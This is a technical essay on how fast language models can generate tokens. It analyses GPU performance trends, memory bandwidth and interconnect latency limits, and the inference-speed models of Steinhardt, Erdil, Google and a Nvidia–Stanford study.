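Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued since 2018 that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law. The claim, known as Huang's law, has never had a fixed wording. In a 2020 article quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, the journalist Christopher Mims wrote that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years, which is more than 41% a year. Epoch AI's 2022 study tested Huang's own version, 25-fold in five years, or 90% a year. Dally's figure of 1,000-fold in ten years is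 100% a year. At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia claimed 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% a year.

The last version compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with a Blackwell chip at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second with sparsity. Dividing the Blackwell figure by four to convert it to 16-bit operations, and by two to remove the effect of sparsity, gives about 2,500 trillion. That is 132 times the P100, or growth of 84% a year. Blackwell also puts two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, so the gain per die is 66-fold, or 69% a year. Much of this gain came in 2017, when the V100 introduced matrix units and raised 16-bit performance from 21 to 125 trillion operations a second. Without that sixfold jump, the per-die gain is about 35% a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run trend for 32-bit arithmetic.

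The 1,000-fold gain is real as a comparison of peak specifications, but it is a poor basis for predicting future gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same criticism. Their trend for 16-bit arithmetic across 102 Nvidia GPUs is 62% a year, less than half the rate in the 2024 version of Huang's law. It is higher than the 36% a year that Epoch AI reports for 16-bit arithmetic because Epoch AI tracks ordinary and matrix units separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues put both in one series, arguing that they compete for the same space on the chip. Combining them is a sensible way to describe what buyers got, but it spreads the one-off jump of 2017 over the whole period as if it were steady progress.

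In a June 2026 lecture, Nvidia's Dally put the gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years and added multi-die packaging to the list of causes, according to a summary in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The fivefold increase since the H100 multiplies a factor of two from 4-bit numbers, two from the second die and 1.25 from everything else.

### Dies, packages and racks

The next table follows Nvidia's main data-centre chips over four generations. Arithmetic is for 16-bit numbers without sparsity, and memory bandwidth is for HBM.

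| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.0 | 80 | 0.6 | 156 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 3.35 | 80 | 0.9 | 296 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,200 | 8 | 192 | 1.8 | 275 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 19.2 | 288 | 3.0 | 208 |
| Rubin ÷ A100 | 12.8 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
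| Growth per year | 53% | 46% | 24% | 31% | 5% |

Rubin's figures come from Nvidia's specification table. They are lower than those Wccftech reported at the chip's launch in January 2026, which were 22 TB a second of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB a second between chips.

How much faster Rubin is than Blackwell depends on the number format. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives a factor of five for 4-bit numbers, from 10,000 to 50,000 trillion operations a second. But Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputer hardware, assumes that the 50,000 includes sparsity. If he is right, it should be compared with Blackwell's figure with sparsity, which is 20,000, and Rubin is 2.5 times as fast. For 16-bit numbers, Rubin is 1.8 times as fast.

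Every row of the table counts one package as one GPU. The A100 and H100 have one die each, while the B200 and Rubin have two. These dies are already about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so Nvidia can make a much bigger GPU only by joining several dies. Each B200 die does 1,100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, only 11% more than the H100, and its share of the memory bandwidth is 4 TB a second, 19% more. Almost all of the apparent progress in 16-bit arithmetic from 2022 to 2024 therefore came from putting two dies in one package. Rubin improved each die much more, to 2,000 trillion operations a second and 9.6 TB a second of memory bandwidth.

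From the H100 to Rubin, arithmetic grew 19% a year per die and 42% a year per package. Nvidia also links more packages into each machine. A standard H100 server connected eight GPUs at full link speed, and a Rubin rack connects 72, so arithmetic per machine grew 36-fold in four years, or 146% a year. All three rates are correct, but a forecaster who applies the trend for one unit to another can be off by a large factor within a few years. Nvidia's product names make this mistake easy. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* calls the Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 dies, while Nvidia now sells it as NVL72, after its 72 packages.

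Chipmakers can keep adding dies, but each one needs its own silicon, memory and power, so this does little to improve performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the price of each year's best Nvidia GPU rose 23% a year from 2007 to 2025. Performance per chip has grown partly because each chip a customer buys contains more silicon.

### The memory wall

In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee warned that processors were improving faster than the memory that supplies them with data, creating a limit they called the memory wall. Gholami and colleagues give an example in which a processor gets 80% of its data from fast nearby memory and must fetch the other 20% from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, and a faster processor no longer finishes sooner.

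The long-run data support the warning. Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. Gholami and colleagues estimate that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold (73% a year), DRAM bandwidth 100-fold (26%) and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold (19%). Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 accelerators, found that 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years (interval 2.1 to 2.6), while memory bandwidth and capacity each took about 4 years to double (intervals 3 to 5 and 3 to 6). Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic speed grew 62% a year, compared with 23% for both memory bandwidth and capacity.

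One reason for the gap is energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites estimates for an older manufacturing process in which fetching 64 bits from DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes only a few. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic much more than the energy needed to send data between chips.

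The newest chips partly break the pattern. From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 5.7-fold and 16-bit arithmetic only 4-fold, so the number of 16-bit operations a chip can do per byte it reads fell from 296 to 208. Nvidia put most of its effort into 4-bit arithmetic. Measured in bit-operations, as in Epoch AI's price series, arithmetic grew about 9-fold over those four years, still faster than memory bandwidth. Either way, writing one reply at a time requires only about one operation per byte, far fewer than even Rubin can do.

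For the speed of a single reply, the bandwidth column matters more than the arithmetic column. The P100 read its memory at 0.73 TB a second, and the B200 reads at 8 TB a second. Bandwidth rose 11-fold over the eight years in which Nvidia claimed a 1,000-fold gain. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 also lets the chip read four times as many weights per second, but little further saving of this kind is left.

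The price of memory bandwidth has also fallen much more slowly than the price of arithmetic. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years, while 16-bit arithmetic per dollar doubled every two years. Nvidia rarely publishes prices, so the researchers had to leave out about a third of the chips, but missing prices can't easily explain such a large difference. Even if a company's cost per operation halves every two years, its cost of providing fast replies is unlikely to fall as quickly.

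### Delay between chips

Bandwidth figures don't include latency, the time before the first data arrives. Engineers can raise bandwidth by running more wires side by side, but the extra wires don't make the first data arrive sooner. A message between chips has to leave one processor, pass through the link's circuits and often a switch, and wait for the other processor to detect it, and most of these steps happen one after another.

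Gholami and colleagues state that latency has been even harder to improve than bandwidth, relying on earlier research rather than new measurements. Del Sozzo and colleagues call latency equally relevant but analyse only memory size and bandwidth, and Epoch AI's figures for links between chips also measure only bandwidth. Latency has probably improved least, because the delays at each step add up, but nobody in this literature gives a yearly rate for it.

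Higher bandwidth does little to speed up an exchange between chips when most of the time is fixed delay. One of Llama 3-8B's 4,096-number vectors takes up about 8 KB at 16 bits per number. Quoted link bandwidths count traffic in both directions, so only half is available for sending. At that rate, the H100 can send the vector in about 18 nanoseconds and Rubin in about 5. If the fixed delay is one microsecond, Rubin's links shorten the whole exchange by only about 1%, despite having more than three times the bandwidth. When several chips share one model, they must make many such exchanges, one after another, for every token.

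## 2022 to 2024: the first estimates of how fast a language model could run

Dividing a model among many chips gets around the limited memory bandwidth of any one of them. In 2022, Steinhardt calculated how much this could shorten a forward pass, because if AI systems one day do research, their speed will matter. He treated a model as a chain of matrix multiplications, usually two per layer, and ignored the steps between them, which take less computation.

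### Dividing one multiplication among many chips

One A100 takes about 25 microseconds to multiply a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights by the vectors for 256 requests. Four A100s can split the work, each holding a 2,048 by 2,048 block of the matrix and multiplying it by the matching half of each vector. Adding the partial results in pairs gives the same answer. Each chip needs about 6 microseconds for arithmetic, 6 for reading memory and 5 for exchanging vectors. These steps can overlap, so four chips are about four times as fast as one, and their arithmetic units stay busy.

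More generally, let each chip hold a block m numbers on a side and process a batch of b requests. At two bytes per number, Steinhardt's time for the multiplication is

time = max(4mb/B, (4mb + 2m²)/M, 2m²b/C),

where B is the network bandwidth, M the memory bandwidth and C the chip's operations per second. The terms are the times for exchanging vectors, using memory and doing arithmetic. If m and b both shrink, the arithmetic shrinks fastest, so below a certain size the chip spends longer moving data than calculating.

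For A100s grouped eight to a machine, with an assumed 2 TB a second between machines, the smallest efficient blocks take 1.2 microseconds. Steinhardt expected 4 to 5 microseconds in practice, because real programs use only 30 to 50% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and each step has a fixed delay of about 1.5 microseconds. At that speed, DeepMind's Chinchilla, which does 160 matrix multiplications in a row, would take about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or 1,400 tokens a second. That is about 110 times human speed, and it would require roughly 500 to 2,000 GPUs.

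The time per multiplication is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the network's bandwidth. At 0.4 TB a second, the same formula gives 21 microseconds instead of 1.2.

### Trading throughput for speed

An operator can also deliberately go below the efficient size. The work on each chip is like a box whose dimensions are the two sides of the block and the batch size. The arithmetic is proportional to the box's volume, and the data moved is proportional to the area of its faces. Dividing all three dimensions by k therefore divides the arithmetic by k³ but the data by only k². Data movement now limits the speed, so the multiplication takes 1/k² as long, and the arithmetic units are busy only 1/k of the time.

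Here is what k = 2 does to a group of 64 GPUs that serves 256 requests at once, if the rule holds exactly:

| | Efficient | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs sharing the model | 64 | 256 |
| Requests in the batch | 256 | 128 |
| Tokens a second for each request | 50 | 200 |
| GPUs per request | 0.25 | 2 |
| Tokens a second from each GPU | 200 | 100 |

Using eight times as much hardware for each request generates its tokens four times as fast. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* restates this rule as speed quadrupling each time the cost per token doubles, and adds that the rule eventually fails because of fixed delays.

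Steinhardt knew about the delays but left them out of the rule. He expected each multiplication on the A100 to take 4.5 microseconds, of which about 3 shrink as k rises and the other 1.5 are fixed delays. With k = 2, the total falls to about 2.3 microseconds, so the speed doubles instead of quadrupling as it would under the rule. No value of k could raise it to more than three times the original speed.

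### What Google measured

In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) measured the speed of Google's PaLM models on TPU v4 chips and compared two ways of dividing the weights among the chips. With each matrix cut into strips, every chip still has to exchange complete vectors, so communication takes about as long on 64 chips as on 8. With roughly square blocks, as in Steinhardt's scheme, communication time falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of chips. For layers of the usual shape, square blocks need less communication once there are more than 16 chips.

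The next table gives four of their configurations for writing, all with a context of about 2,000 tokens. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that the model used.

| Model and aim | Chips | Batch size | Milliseconds per token | Tokens a second per request | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, fast replies | 16 | 32 | 11 | 88 | 8% |
| PaLM 62B, high throughput | 8 | 512 | 80 | 13 | 37% |
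| PaLM 540B, fast replies | 64 | 64 | 28.5 | 35 | 14% |
| PaLM 540B, high throughput | 64 | 512 | 94 | 11 | 33% |

At the efficient settings, both models wrote at about human speed. At the fast settings, the larger model wrote at nearly 3 times human speed and the smaller one at nearly 7 times, partly because these settings used 8-bit weights. With 16-bit weights, the fastest time for PaLM 540B was 36.9 milliseconds per token.

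These figures allow a rough test of the k-squared rule. For the larger model, utilisation fell by a factor of 2.4 between the efficient and the fast setting, which should have made it 5.6 times faster, but it ran only 3.3 times faster. For the smaller model, utilisation fell by a factor of 4.6, which should have made it 21 times faster, but it ran only 7 times faster. The test is rough because the engineers also changed the number format, and the larger model ran on 64 chips in both settings. But the fast settings stored each weight in fewer bits, which should have added to their speed, so the rule looks too optimistic even for these modest speedups.

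At their rated speeds, the 64 chips should take about 7 milliseconds to read the weights of PaLM 540B at the fast setting, and about 4 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Most of the 28.5 milliseconds was therefore spent on something else. Communication between the chips is the most likely explanation, since Pope and colleagues found that it became a limit for both layouts as they added chips.

The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one but took only 2.5 times as long per token. Pope and colleagues estimated that the shortest achievable time per token grows roughly with the square root of model size. A larger model has more weights to read, but an operator can spread it over more chips before communication between them cancels the benefit.

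### The estimate of 50 tokens a second

In his January 2024 post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil also estimated how fast a language model could run. On an A100, a matrix multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes at least about 100 microseconds. A model with about 100 layers and two multiplications in each therefore needs at least about 20 milliseconds per token (200 × 100 microseconds), which limits it to about 50 tokens a second. Erdil gave this as the reason nobody was serving language models much faster.

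Steinhardt had allowed only 4 to 5 microseconds for the same step on the same kind of chip. Most of the disagreement is about how much of the chip's capacity can be wasted. Even the smallest multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, which is under 5% of a 100-microsecond multiplication but nearly all of a 5-microsecond one. A chip therefore needs 100 microseconds to work efficiently, but it can finish a smaller piece much sooner if most of its capacity is wasted. Two hundred multiplications at 4.5 microseconds each would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second, not counting communication between chips.

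Both times per multiplication are for the A100 and its software, and would be different on another chip. The count of 200 depends on the model. Erdil assumed that the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer run in parallel, as they do in PaLM. Running them one after the other roughly doubles the number of sequential steps, but the effect on speed can be much smaller. When Pope and colleagues made PaLM 540B run the two steps in sequence at a batch size of 512, each token took only 14% longer. Erdil also assumed that each pass produces one token.

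Fifty tokens a second was a reasonable figure for the services people could buy. Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* reports that in April 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 370 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 1,200 words a minute, or about 27 tokens a second. Within about two months GPT-4 was up to 12 tokens a second. A comment under the piece gives later measurements. A preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023 wrote about 50 tokens a second shortly after its release and about 20 later. The GPT-3.5 Turbo version from the same month slowed from about 100 tokens a second to 50.

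The measurements gave less support to 50 tokens a second as a maximum. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already reached twice that speed by the time the post appeared, and PaLM 62B had exceeded it in 2022, although both were probably smaller than the model Erdil had in mind. The drop in speed after release also suggests that speed depended heavily on how OpenAI ran its models. The company may have put more requests in each batch as more customers arrived.

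### Is a fast but worse model a faster thinker?

Readers of the post mostly accepted the arithmetic and argued about what it meant. One pointed out that 50 tokens a second is about 5 lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, more than a hundred times what a developer usually writes. Erdil replied that the comparison should account for quality, because a program that picks tokens at random can be faster than any useful language model. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a difficult task.

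The best answer from Erdil's critics was to compare speeds only on tasks that both systems can do, preferably the hardest of those. On that basis, one critic put the language models of the time at 10 to 100 times human speed. Erdil objected that by the same logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The critic accepted this, and it doesn't weaken the argument, because a calculator is faster at sums. But in early 2024 the shared tasks were mostly short, so the models' speed on them was little evidence of how fast they could do research, which they couldn't yet do by themselves.

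Another commenter proposed that whenever a machine-learning system reaches human level at a task, it can do the task significantly faster than a person. Erdil gave a counterexample from chess, though it involved conventional programs rather than machine learning. Around 1997, IBM's Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. A chess program on an ordinary PC would have needed far more time than a human player to play as well. The commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, because PCs had very little memory and people were better at choosing which moves to examine.

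Whoever is right about the PCs, Deep Blue shows that a machine's speed at a task depends on how much hardware its owner can afford. Erdil accepted a narrower version of the proposal, which is that the computing needed to match people at a task tends to fall steeply, so machines can quickly go from much slower than people to much faster.

### Do better models have to be slower?

In 2024 the evidence favoured Erdil's view that better models run more slowly. More layers mean more sequential steps, GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5, and PaLM's latency grew with its size. But all of these comparisons hold the hardware roughly constant. In Steinhardt's formula, a model's width doesn't affect its speed, because a wider matrix can be spread over more chips, and only additional layers add sequential steps. The square-root relation that Google measured between latency and size falls between Steinhardt's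 idealised case and latency proportional to size.

As an extreme case, one commenter imagined a machine with a separate multiplier for each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights. The commenter estimated that it would need about 300,000 times as much silicon as an H100 and would work through layers about a million times faster than the brain. Another commenter objected that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the chip's clock couldn't tick faster than about 300,000 times a second.

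The first commenter answered that engineers would use thousands of separate chips, joined by optical fibre and each with its own clock. That solves the clock problem, but signals still need time to travel between chips, and the layers have to run in order. Even if such a machine is physically possible, it may not be worth building. The commenter who proposed it thought slower systems serving many users would earn more from the same silicon.

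In *llms can be faster*, Gwern argued that to judge how fast a human-level AI could be, people should look at demonstrations of very low latency, such as Meta's Llama running on chips from the company Groq, rather than at ordinary chatbots. That is good advice for learning what is possible, but a demonstration may use a smaller model, so it doesn't necessarily show how fast the best models of the day could run.

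By early 2026, OpenAI was offering a version of GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, at 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, according to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*. That is 20 times Erdil's 2024 estimate and about 77 times human speed. Cerebras doesn't use A100s, so this doesn't contradict what Erdil wrote about that chip, but it shows that 50 tokens a second is not a general limit.

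It also weakens the idea that better models must be slower, because the new model was far more capable and far faster than the GPT-4 of 2023. OpenAI hasn't published its size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the hardware and how much from a smaller model. Anthropic, meanwhile, had launched a fast tier for its Opus 4.6, which shows that the same model's standard speed wasn't the fastest it could run.

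## 2025: what limits the speed of a single reply

Steinhardt's rule for trading hardware for speed left out the fixed delays whenever chips exchange results. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a 2025 paper for Epoch AI, Erdil built a new model around those delays. It uses a language model's design and a chip's specifications to calculate the highest serial speed the language model can reach on that kind of chip.

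### Reading weights and exchanging results

When N chips share a model, each reads only 1/N of the weights for every token. The chips do the arithmetic while they read the weights. For batches of up to about 300 requests on an H100 with 16-bit weights, the arithmetic takes less time than the reading, so the calculation can leave it out.

After each matrix multiplication, the chips have to combine their partial results using an all-reduce, an operation that adds up the results and gives the total to every chip taking part. If n chips pass data around a ring, adding up the results takes n − 1 hops from one chip to the next, and handing out the total takes another n − 1. If each matrix is cut into roughly square blocks, about √N chips take part in each all-reduce. A standard layer has four multiplications in a row, two for attention and two for the feed-forward network, so it needs four all-reduces.

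Let T be the number of layers times the collectives per layer times the time for one hop. Let R be the time one chip would need to read all the weights, which is their size in bytes divided by the chip's memory bandwidth. Then

time per token = 2T(√N − 1) + R/N.

Splitting a model across more chips shortens the time needed to read its weights but lengthens the time the chips spend communicating. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 GB of weights at 16 bits. With four collectives (exchanges of data among the chips) per layer and 1 microsecond per hop, the communication time per token, T, is 0.32 milliseconds if each collective takes one hop. An H100 reads 3.3 TB a second, so R, the time one chip would take to read all the weights once, is 42.4 milliseconds.

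| H100s sharing the model | Communication (ms) | Reading (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 89 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 5.30 | 6.47 | 154 |
| 16 | 1.92 | 2.65 | 4.57 | 219 |
| 26 | 2.62 | 1.63 | 4.26 | 235 |
| 64 | 4.48 | 0.66 | 5.14 | 194 |
| 256 | 9.60 | 0.17 | 9.77 | 102 |

To find the best number of chips, differentiate the formula with respect to N and set the result to zero. This gives T/√N = R/N², so N = (R/T)^(2/3), which is 26 for these figures. At that point R/N equals T√N, and the whole expression simplifies to

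minimum time per token = 3 × T^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2T.

For Llama 3 70B, the main term is 4.90 milliseconds. Subtracting the correction 2T, which is 0.64 milliseconds, leaves 4.26 milliseconds per token, or 235 tokens a second. (Epoch AI's table has 234 because of rounding.) This is 18 times human speed. Adding chips can't raise the speed above this limit, regardless of cost, and 16 chips already reach 93% of it.

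The formula makes one pessimistic assumption, that chips can't read weights while they wait for each other. Erdil points out that each H100 has 50 MB of cache on the processor, so 35 chips can hold a whole layer of a model this size and could load the next layer early. If 35 chips did all of their reading while they waited, only communication would add to the time per token, and the speed would rise to about 320 tokens a second.

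### What better hardware buys

Without the correction, the minimum time is proportional to the two-thirds power of the hop time and the cube root of the reading time. The next table gives the resulting speedups with and without the correction.

| Change | Gain in speed, main term only | Gain for Llama 3 70B, with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth doubles | 26% | 31% |
| Hop time halves | 59% | 54% |
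| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic per second doubles | 0% | 0% |

Each row assumes the operator readjusts the number of chips. Doubling the bandwidth lowers the best number of chips for Llama 3 70B from 26 to 16, because reading from memory takes less time, so dividing it among more chips saves less. Storing each weight in half as many bytes has the same effect as doubling the bandwidth, and removing half the collectives has the same effect as halving the hop time. Faster arithmetic lets the chips serve a larger batch at the same speed, which lowers the cost per token but doesn't make tokens arrive sooner.

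Ordinary progress in GPUs therefore speeds up a single reply much less than it improves the chips. From the A100 of 2020 to the Rubin of 2026, arithmetic per chip grew 12.8-fold and memory bandwidth 9.6-fold. If the hop time stayed the same, the formula gives a speedup of only about 2.1 times, or 13% a year. Epoch AI also used a more detailed version of the model to compare three older generations. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, it gives a maximum of 105 tokens a second on the V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. Between the last two, arithmetic roughly tripled and bandwidth rose by two thirds, but the maximum speed rose by only 15%.

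Groq's chips hold weights in on-chip memory and read them at up to 80 TB a second, 24 times as fast as an H100. If reply speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, Groq's replies should be about 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 Groq served the same models two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips. This is only a rough check, because Groq also links its chips differently.

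### Why the k-squared rule breaks

Under Steinhardt's rule, speed can keep quadrupling because smaller blocks mean smaller messages, which take less time to send. In Erdil's model, however, even the shortest message takes at least a microsecond per hop, and dividing the AI model among more chips adds hops.

In the k = 2 example of the previous section, four times as many GPUs shared the model and each request ran four times as fast. In the table for Llama 3 70B, quadrupling the number of chips from 4 to 16 makes the model 2.5 times as fast, but going from 16 to 64 makes it 11% slower, and going from 64 to 256 nearly halves its speed. At the largest sizes, an operator would connect the chips in a tree instead of a ring. The delay would still grow, but only with the logarithm of the number of chips.

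The volume of data matters for large batches. For a model with vectors of 10,000 numbers and a batch of 100, Epoch AI estimates that moving the data adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce in an H100 server. Operators who want fast replies therefore use small batches, which is much of the reason fast replies cost more.

### The cost of starting each step

In practice, an exchange between chips takes longer than its hops alone would. The more detailed version of Erdil's model takes its delays from the code of NCCL, Nvidia's software library for moving data between GPUs. An all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds to start, plus 1.2 for each additional chip in the same server and 10 for each doubling of the number of servers. Launching a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on the GPU, takes about another 4 microseconds.

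The two startup delays occur 320 times per token in Llama 3 70B, for a total of 3.5 milliseconds. Even with unlimited memory bandwidth and instant hops, this would limit the model to 289 tokens a second. Adding this to the minimum of 4.26 milliseconds per token lowers the maximum speed to 130 tokens a second. The same calculation for Llama 3 8B lowers its maximum from 966 to about 410 tokens a second.

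In 2024 the fastest service using Nvidia chips, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis, generated about 400 tokens a second with Llama 3 8B and 150 with Llama 3 70B. The estimate is close for the smaller model but too low for the larger one. Epoch AI's detailed model couldn't match the service's combination of speed and price for the larger one either, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must have used speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI's model fits the data with that assumption.

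The conclusion is plausible, but it makes the test less convincing, because outsiders couldn't check what software the provider ran. Erdil writes that the model predicts many facts without having been fitted to data. Its delays and bandwidths do come from specifications and Nvidia's code. But to predict which speed a provider would choose to sell, he set the value customers place on speed to match the market.

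Start-up time matters on a single chip too. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, serving one request at a time on four kinds of Nvidia GPU, and calls the usual account based on memory bandwidth "true but incomplete". On the L4, a small data-centre GPU, a token took 62.3 milliseconds with 16-bit weights, close to the limit set by memory. Storing the weights in 4 bits cuts the data to a quarter, which should have made the model about four times as fast. Three software packages all reduced memory traffic this way, but their speedups differed widely. One common package made the model 5% faster and another made it 38% faster. The third, with code tuned for that generation of chips, made it 3.6 times as fast.

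### Larger, deeper and longer

The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, which is the length of the vectors. Putting this into the formula makes the minimum time per token proportional to layers × width^(2/3). Doubling a model's width quadruples its parameters but makes each token take only 59% longer. Doubling the number of layers only doubles the parameters, but it also doubles the time per token, because each added layer brings its own exchanges. A company that wanted a large model to think quickly would make it as wide and shallow as it could without making it worse.

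Developers usually increase depth and width together. In one well-known family of DeepMind models, the number of layers grew with about the fourth root of the parameter count. In that case, the time per token grows with the square root of model size, so a model with four times as many parameters writes at half the speed. This agrees with the estimate by Pope and colleagues. Erdil reads shortest times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds from their graph for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Given the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

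The rule also works surprisingly well for the Llama models. It predicts that Llama 3 70B should be 3.0 times slower than the 8B model, and the measured gap was 2.7 times. The full formula does worse, predicting a gap of 4.1 times, because Llama 3 70B has more layers than the fourth-root relation predicts. Fixed overheads, which the formula ignores, slow the small model proportionally more, which narrows the measured gap. Epoch AI warns against reading too much into the rule's agreement with the measurements, because several neglected effects seem to cancel out.

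These are the maximum speeds from the simple formula for five models on H100s:

| Model | Number of H100s | Tokens a second | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 | 74x |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 | 18x |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 | 11x |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 86 | 7x |
| GPT-4 (design as reported by outsiders) | 173 | 56 | 4x |

The figure for GPT-4 is close to the 50 tokens a second that Erdil had estimated in 2024 by a different route.

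All of these speeds are for short texts. As a conversation gets longer, the chips must read a growing KV cache along with the weights. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, which take up about 244 GB, and its cache grows by 360 KB with every token, so a context of 100,000 tokens needs 36 GB. For a single request, this adds 15% to the data the chips read and, by the cube-root rule, slows the model by only about 5%. But while the chips can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests, they must read a separate cache for each request. With seven requests of this length, they read about as much cache as weights. With 64, they read ten times as much data in total as they would for short texts, and the maximum speed falls by more than half.

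A model's designers can shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model with openly available weights, stores a compressed vector that takes only about 60 KB per token, a sixth of what Mistral Large 2 uses, but its attention step takes about four times as much arithmetic. Erdil finds that arithmetic often becomes the limit for such models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. Faster arithmetic can then make their replies arrive sooner, which it generally doesn't do for other models.

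### A higher ceiling from Nvidia

Researchers at Nvidia and Stanford reached much higher limits with a similar method in *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025). They calculate the time for each operation in a model as the larger of its arithmetic time and its memory time, then add the time chips spend waiting for collective operations. They assume 8-bit weights and, for the highest speeds, a single request. Their standard system has up to 128 chips, each reading about 4 TB a second from HBM3, the kind of memory the H100 uses.

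The results changed between versions. The next table compares the first version's results for a context of 4,000 tokens with the figures one of the researchers later presented in a talk (Sankaralingam, in *Serving Intelligence*).

| Model | 8 chips, first version | 8 chips, talk | 128 chips, first version | 128 chips, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 381 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 | 80 | 776 | 780 |
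| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 522 | 661 | 2,400 |

The Llama figures hardly changed. The lower speed for the 70B model on 8 chips probably reflects a longer context, since the first version gives 378 tokens a second for a context of 128,000 tokens. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 on 8 chips rose tenfold because the calculation changed. In this mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain 256 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token uses 8 of them, plus one that every token uses. But in the first version's equations, the chips read every expert's weights for every token. Eight chips need about 21 milliseconds to read all 671 GB, which allows 48 tokens a second, close to the 52 in the table. Sankaralingam lists 61 billion parameters as active for each token. Reading only those takes 1.9 milliseconds and allows about 525 tokens a second, almost exactly the later figure.

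The later accounting is right for a single request. With a large batch, different requests use different experts, so the chips read nearly all of them. The change matters for other models too, because it means a very large model can write quickly if each token uses only a small part of it. The square-root rule for model size applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

The talk also claims that "established technologies can easily get to 5000 user tokens/second", or about 385 times human speed. Of the eight models in its table, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which uses 5 billion parameters per token, reaches that speed. Llama 3 405B runs at less than a sixth of that speed on the same 128 chips.

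### Why the two ceilings differ

In Erdil's detailed model, Llama 3 405B with 8-bit weights reaches at most 122 tokens a second, on 48 H100s with speculative decoding. In the Nvidia study, it reaches 776 without speculative decoding. Almost all of the difference comes from how long chips wait for each other.

At 776 tokens a second, each token takes 1.29 milliseconds. Reading 405 GB with 128 chips, each reading 4 TB a second, takes 0.79 milliseconds. That leaves 0.5 milliseconds for everything else, or about 4 microseconds for each of the 126 layers. In Erdil's model, starting four all-reduces and four multiplications takes 43 microseconds per layer before any data has moved. These startup delays alone add up to 5.4 milliseconds per token, which would limit output to 184 tokens a second without speculative decoding.

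The two studies also differ on what happens as the system grows. In Erdil's study, delays increase with every added chip and jump whenever an exchange leaves the server, which holds eight GPUs in H100 systems. The Nvidia researchers assume a fast switch that connects all 128 chips, so adding chips adds little delay. Nvidia's 72-GPU Rubin rack brings real hardware closer to that assumption than it was in 2022. In a graph of speed against the time for one all-reduce, Sankaralingam labels one point "today" and a shorter time "feasible".

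So the 122 is an estimate of what H100s could do with Nvidia's standard 2024 software, and the 776 is closer to what similar memory could do if engineers removed most of the waiting.

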